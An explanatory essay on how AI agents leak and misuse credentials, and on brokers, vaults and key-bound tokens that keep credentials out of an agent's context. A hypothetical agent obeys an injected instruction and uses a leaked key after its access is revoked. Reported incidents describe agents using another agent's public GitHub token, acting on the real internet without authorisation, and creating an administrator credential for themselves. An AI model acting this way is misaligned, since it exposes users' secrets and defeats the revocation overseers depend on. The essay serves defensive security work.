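Suppose Bob is an agent that helps with Alice's newsletter. Through one membrane, she gives him access to her file store and a mail tool that can send test issues to her address. The tool uses an API key that lets anyone who has it email all the subscribers, and a leftover debugging line prints the key every time the tool runs. Bob also has a shell with internet access, which the membrane does not cover. The table shows what happens to the key over an hour.

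| Time | What happens | Where the key is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Bob sends a test issue, and the tool prints the key. The membrane passes the output on as plain data. | Bob's context |
| 11:41 | The harness saves the session to disk. | Also a log file |
| 11:47 | The context is nearly full, so the model writes a summary of its work and includes the key. | Also the summary |
| 11:50 | Bob asks a second agent to check the links in the issue and sends it the summary. | Also the second agent's context |
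| 11:56 | Bob opens a reader's letter with a hidden instruction to post the mail settings to a web address. He does so from his shell. | Also a stranger's server |
| 12:00 | Alice turns off the membrane. | No change |
| 12:01 | Bob calls the mail tool and gets an error. | No change |
| 12:03 | Still trying to finish the test, Bob sends it from his shell with the key. The mail service accepts it. | No change |
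| 12:10 | The stranger writes to every subscriber. | No change |
| 12:25 | Alice deletes Bob's session, log file and summary. | The second agent's context and the stranger's server |
| 12:40 | At Alice's request, the mail service issues a new key and refuses the old one. | The same two places, but it no longer works |

The membrane worked correctly, as the error at 12:01 shows. Bob needed no malice to get around it at 12:03, because he had an unfinished task and a key that would finish it. The summary at 11:47 is also realistic. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) explains, in an account of tests by the British government, that long-running agents shorten their contexts in this way.

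Alice spent fifteen minutes deleting copies before she asked for a new key, and the deletions protected nobody. If the mail service had rejected the old key at noon, the stranger would have had it for four minutes and sent nothing. But the tool has to be repaired before it gets the new key, or the same line of code will print that key too.

Real delays are usually longer. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a theft from one of its researchers in March 2026. The researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, behind a web page that required a Google login. AI had written the page's code, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for the API key it used to call its model.

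The server was open to the internet for several days, but the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR was used to heavy traffic and spurious error messages, and it had received the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it. METR eventually noticed the extra usage and rotated every credential on the machine, which made the stolen key useless.

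### A token that connected separate tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise for agents 122 times on a simulated network, with each agent in its own virtual machine. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised actions on the real internet, including an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project.

One agent created a GitHub account and left the account's access token on a public page there. According to Pignati, agents in separate runs then found the token, took over the account and used it to leave one another messages. One wrote house rules, which included not using up the account's shared quota. The reuse crossed from one company's models to another's, and OpenAI (2026) confirms that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

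This is close to Boebert's example from 1984. AISI had kept the agents apart, and none broke out of its virtual machine. But one agent could write to a public page that the others could read, and the string on that page worked for all of them.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and an error in the instructions made some runs look impossible to win by permitted means. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but the incident shows that current agents can find a credential in text, recognise what it is for and use it without anyone suggesting it.

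Agents can also use one credential to create another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a test at OpenAI, a model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Anyone cleaning up afterwards also has to find the new credential, just as Cloudflare had to find its intruder's second account.

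### Two objections

People and ordinary programs copied tokens carelessly long before there were agents. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, counted almost 24 million secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2024. Kenney and colleagues cite this figure and add that 4.6 per cent of the public repositories GitGuardian scanned contained at least one secret. In the skills study, only 107 of 17,022 skills, or 0.6 per cent, had credentials in their files. The two searches used different methods and definitions, so the lower rate doesn't prove that skill developers are more careful, but it gives no reason to think they are less so.

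The METR theft also depended less on the agent than it first appears. The attacker later installed a separate way to log in to the server, and could probably have read the key from the server's files without the agent's help.

So the objection holds for credentials in source code, but it is weaker for the 352 skills that printed theirs. In an ordinary program, the same debugging line sends a token to a screen or a log, where somebody has to find it and decide to misuse it. In an agent, the line sends the token to a model that may write it into a summary, pass it to a colleague or post it to a stranger's server within a quarter of an hour. A person can make the same mistakes, but one hidden sentence in a reader's letter would rarely cause them.

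A better objection is that nobody has to show a model any access tokens. Alice's mail tool could have left its key out of its output and returned only the word "sent". Bob would then have had only a name for the tool, which is useless outside his own harness, much like a file descriptor number. An agent can't carry out Boebert's attack by copying text that contains no credentials.

This is correct, and it means that the weakness comes from how people build agents, not from language models themselves. But leaving the token out of the model's instructions is not enough. Chen and colleagues put their mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments, where developers usually keep them, and printed output still exposed credentials in 394 of the 520 skills. As long as a script holds the credential and the model reads what the script prints, one careless line of code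 is enough to expose the credential to the model. A credential broker removes the credential from the script as well, and adds it to a request only after the request has left the agent's reach.

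## Keeping credentials out of the model's text: CapSeal and a vault experiment

A credential broker holds a key for an agent and adds it to the agent's requests. The agent knows only the name of a connector, which is the broker's record of one outside service and the key for it. Suppose Alice moves her bulk-mail key into a broker and gives Bob a connector called `newsletter-mail`. When Bob sends a test issue:

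1. His script writes a request to the mail service and puts `newsletter-mail` where the key would normally go.
2. The request leaves Bob's sandbox, the isolated environment where his scripts run, and reaches the broker.
3. The broker looks up the name in its own table. It checks that the connector is active and that the request is going to the mail service.
4. The broker adds the real key and sends the request on.
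5. The mail service replies, and the broker passes the reply back to Bob.

The leftover debugging line still runs, but it can print only the connector's name. That name is a local index, like a file descriptor number, and works only with the broker in Bob's session. The stranger who got Bob's mail settings at 11:56 would have received "newsletter-mail", which the mail service doesn't accept as a key.

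If Alice disables the connector at noon, Bob's attempt to send the issue from his shell at 12:03 fails too. The name is still in his log, his summary and the second agent's context, but she doesn't have to delete those copies or ask for a new key. Unless she links the connector to the membrane around her file store, revoking the membrane doesn't disable the connector, so she has to remember to do both.

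She also has to decide how much the broker should check. Her original mail tool could send test issues only to her own address. If the broker checks only that a request is going to the mail service, Bob can send that service any request from his shell, including one that emails everybody. He would never see the key, but he would have more authority than the tool gave him. To preserve the old limit, the broker has to read each request and refuse any recipient except Alice.

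### How CapSeal limits a request

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes a prototype broker that checks the contents of requests as well as their destination. The broker runs on the same computer as the agent, which starts by opening a session with it. The broker uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end of the connection, so one program can't pose as another.

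The agent then asks for permission to do something specific. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent gets a handle that works only in that session and over that connection. A handle for Bob's test issues might have these terms:

```
credential    the mail key, by name
method        POST
host          api.mail.example
path          /v1/send
body          must fit the form for a test issue, with Alice as recipient
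expires       after 30 minutes or 20 uses
```

Each time Bob uses the handle, he also sends a sequence number, a random value and the time. The broker rejects repeats, so resending a recorded message fails. Alice can revoke the handle at any point, and the broker then refuses it.

A component called an executor carries out each type of action. The executor for web requests checks the method, host, path, size and headers, and compares the body with the agreed form. It refuses any request where the agent has supplied its own authorization header. It also removes credentials from the reply before the agent sees it.

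The executor for SSH, a protocol for running commands on other computers, is stricter. Programs often use an SSH key without seeing it, by connecting to another program that signs whatever they send. Jin and colleagues rejected this because an agent could use the signatures for logins that nobody intended. Instead, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself. In their example, the handle specifies one computer, one user and the start of the command, and allows at most three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also checks the other computer's public key, so an impostor using that computer's name can't receive the login.

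The design assumes an attacker who can give the agent text to read, tamper with descriptions of its tools and control outside services. It also assumes that the operating system prevents the agent from accessing the broker's memory and files. Someone with full administrator rights could still read the keys. A skill with enough of the user's privileges to open the broker's files could also read them, without needing a handle.

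### CapSeal's test results

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. They ran three scripted scenarios for web requests and three for SSH. Each set included an ordinary task, an attempt to make the agent reveal its key, and an attempt to make it use the key for something outside its limits.

| Result | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
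| Revealed the web API key | 100% | 0% |
| Revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Used a credential outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
| Completed the ordinary task | 100% | 100% |

The reported confidence intervals correspond to about 100 trials per scenario. Only the first row shows a difference between the systems, and that difference is expected because an agent can't reveal a key it never had. In the third row, the baselines never misused a credential either, so the test provides no evidence that CapSeal's limits on hosts, paths and commands would stop an attack that otherwise works.

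The speed results are more informative. CapSeal raised the median time for a web request from 0.16 to 0.31 milliseconds, and for an SSH command from 7.47 to 7.68 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues used local servers and left the language model out of the measurement. A model usually takes far longer than the added delay to write the request, so the delay is not a good reason to reject this kind of broker.

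### Sixteen probes of a commercial vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the sandbox where agents' programs run and looked for credentials everywhere such a program might find them. They had written down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The second used one for GitHub, and the code requested the account's identity without supplying a credential. GitHub returned it, so the vault must have added the key after the request left the program.

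Other probes searched the sandbox for the key but did not find it in the 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials. The program's own copy of the GitHub request had no key in it either. The researchers also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lacking a key, even while the GitHub connector was attached. The code also tried two internal addresses from which programs on cloud computers can sometimes get credentials, and both attempts timed out.

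All 16 probes, in seven groups of one to five, gave the expected security result. Kenney and colleagues warn that the sample can't be used to estimate how often the vault would fail, because it is small and was deliberately chosen.

The FRED connector, however, failed because FRED expects the key in the web address and the vault was configured to send it in a header. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing, and no credential leaked. The 16 successes include the GitHub call that worked, but the failed FRED call isn't counted as a failure anywhere.

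It also weakens the first experiment. Kenney and colleagues planned a successful call in each experiment as a control, because finding no leaked credential means little unless the vault is known to be supplying one. The FRED experiment never had that control, but the GitHub experiment did and also repeated the echo test with two of the services, so the main finding rests on the GitHub experiment.

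The tests did not cover some cases. One is a redirect, in which an approved service sends the client to another address, and a broker that doesn't check the new address might send the key there too. Another is an approved service that an attacker has taken over.

### What the vault's makers think remains

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings.

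| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| A program finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A credential leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Somebody misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |
| Content from outside contains hostile instructions | 25 | 12 |
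| A connector has too much access | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the researchers' judgments. None of the 16 probes involved a hostile instruction, and Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step is a test with an established set of such attacks. The first row looks optimistic, because a vault removes the reason to paste a key into a prompt but doesn't prevent anyone from doing so.

The last two rows are the most believable, since a vendor has no motive to exaggerate them. The figure for a connector with too much access falls only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what the service allows with the key. If Alice stores a key that can be used to email every subscriber, it still can be. The figure for hostile instructions falls from 25 to 12, because they can no longer extract the key but can still influence what Bob does with the connector.

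### Tokens bound to an agent's key

The other approach lets the agent handle a token but makes the token useless without a private key, as DPoP does for OAuth. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, September 2026) proposes a version for agents that pass work to one another.

In one example, a traveller in Los Angeles asks an agent called Atlas to plan a trip to Paris, and signs a token that names Atlas and sets a budget of $5,000. Atlas then signs a narrower token for a flight agent, with a budget of $1,500. A booking service that receives the second token can check the whole chain and confirm that each step grants no more than the one before. It can also ask the flight agent to sign a random string. The signature proves that the agent has the private key for the identity in the token.

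This works better than a broker between companies, because Atlas can delegate to an agent at another firm without both firms using the same broker. But it makes revocation harder, because a booking service that checks the chain without contacting anyone can't learn that the traveller has changed their mind. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest making tokens expire after about five minutes, or having the service look up every earlier token in the chain, which takes longer as the chain grows.

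They don't report any measurements, and the design worryingly lets each service choose whether to require proof of the private key. At a service that doesn't require it, the token is an ordinary bearer credential.

The ban on bearer tokens that Alan Karp reported in August, in the discussion Thierry started, also covered Macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that let a holder add restrictions before passing a token on. The task force behind the ban is very probably the Delegated Authority Task Force at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. In February, Karp mentioned working with it (Karp (2026), in *Delegation technologies*). On 17 November, its members agreed on a draft report that Karp contributed to. The foundation's steering committee has yet to approve the report.

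In their draft *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) call bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of an agent system, mainly because tokens tend to turn up in logs and agents' contexts, where they can be stolen. They also compare how several families of specifications handle revocation and find that all of them depend on reaching a server that tracks what is still valid.

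As with DPoP, the binding doesn't help if the private key leaks along with the token. In March, somebody on a mailing list suggested that only tokens made of plain bits lose confinement. Karp replied that anyone who can share such a token can also share a signed certificate along with its secret key (Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*).

Zagidulin and Caballero therefore want a more predictable component outside the agent to hold the key and sign on the agent's behalf. Subramanian and Sengupta have a similar component, which they call a wallet. They warn that all its refusals must look the same, or an agent could learn private details by trying one request after another.

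Such a component is a credential broker that holds a signing key instead of an API key. So the two approaches are closer than they first appear, and a careful design would use both. The broker keeps the secret out of Bob's context, and the binding protects any token that leaks from a log or the service's records. Neither prevents Bob from making requests for a stranger who asks him to. Zagidulin and Caballero accept this, and for the same reason they don't value rules against passing a permission on. Someone can get around such a rule by relaying requests, which hides the delegation from everyone else.

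### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Common practice still lags somewhat behind the task force. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July release, leaves authorization optional. Clients that use it over the web send a bearer token with every request.

The specification does tie each token to one server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on, so a dishonest calendar server can't use Alice's calendar token to read her mail. But a thief who copies that token from a log can use it at the calendar server until it expires. MCP servers that run as programs on the user's own computer are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, where a careless print statement can expose them.

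Two drafts by individuals, neither of them a standard, propose something stronger. Ambekar (2026), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession*, would let MCP use tokens bound to a private key. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, would replace API keys by giving every agent its own signing key. Hardt argues that a secret that people have to copy to wherever a program runs will eventually end up "somewhere it shouldn't be."

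According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft from July, no existing standard can revoke a whole tree of delegated credentials in under a second.

### Placeholders in agent products

In May, VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported that credentials still passed through the agent in most MCP deployments. The large AI companies now sell an alternative.

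Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a broker for agents that run on the company's platform. A developer stores a key in a vault, and the agent's scripts get a meaningless placeholder in an environment variable. When a request leaves the sandbox for an approved site, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the key. If the developer changes or deletes the key, running sessions pick up the change without a restart. Anthropic checks for changes only periodically, so the old key may remain in use for a while. In a session with several agents, all of them can use the vault's credentials.

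The security company Pluto Security tested this system from outside. Its *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that the vault's credentials never entered the sandbox, but that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access unless the developer limits it, so an agent could still send out whatever else it had read.

OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar feature called domain secrets. The model receives a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate component adds the real value only for approved sites.

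With this method, a site's reply could still expose the key to the model. In OpenAI's example, the approved site is an echo service, which returns the headers it receives, including the dummy key, and the developer asks the model to describe what it sees. OpenAI states that real values don't appear in the model's context. That would require something to remove the key from the reply, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a step. Kenney and colleagues used echo services only as sites that the vault had not approved, so their experiment doesn't show whether Corvic's product keeps the model from seeing a key that an approved site returns.

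Anthropic's placeholders have a related problem because, by default, Anthropic replaces them with the real key in the body of a request as well as in its headers. Suppose Bob has a connector to a service that stores notes, and a hostile instruction tells him to save a note containing the placeholder. Anthropic would replace the placeholder with the key, and the service would store the key in the note. Bob could then read the note and have the key in his context, because Anthropic makes substitutions only in outgoing requests. Restricting the replacement to headers prevents this, and Anthropic recommends limiting the approved sites too.

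For the same reason, a broker can hide one credential and still let another into the sandbox. Some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary session token, which the client then uses to make its requests. Anthropic warns that this token arrives in the sandbox in readable form, and advises developers to make the exchange themselves and put the session token in the vault.

Other tools also use placeholders, with exceptions that a developer might overlook. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes sandboxes in which the agent normally sees only a dummy value, but one setting passes real OAuth tokens through. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, has a proxy that gives scripts placeholders, but it is off by default. Turning it on doesn't protect old copies of keys, and OpenClaw acknowledges in its documentation that an agent can still read a key left in an ordinary file.

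### What a broker leaves open

A broker cannot check why Bob makes a request. Suppose Alice gives him a connector for sending the finished newsletter to all subscribers, and a reader's letter contains hidden instructions to add a link to a fraudulent site. If Bob follows them, his request still goes to the right service, has the right form and carries a valid handle, so even CapSeal would approve it. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve actions such as deletion, payments and publishing. A design like CaMeL could also help, because its labels would show that the link came from the reader's letter. CaMeL and a broker work well together, since CaMeL restricts which actions an agent takes and the broker restricts which credentials those actions can use.

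A broker also can't reliably protect secrets inside documents. If Bob reads the newsletter notes through a connector to Alice's file store, the broker protects the credential for the store but returns the text of the notes, including the pasted mail key. The broker can search replies for keys it holds, but it doesn't hold the mail key, so it can only look for text that resembles a key, and it will miss some. A broker in front of Salesforce would likewise have returned Cloudflare's support cases to any agent with permission to read them.

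Nor does disabling a connector affect what Bob has already learned through it, such as the subscribers' names.

The broker is a tempting target because it keeps many people's keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which discovered in 2024 that somebody had accessed users' stored secrets without authorisation. It advised the affected users to replace their credentials. If a thief copies Alice's mail key out of the broker, disabling `newsletter-mail` stops Bob but not the thief, so Alice still has to ask the mail service for a new key.
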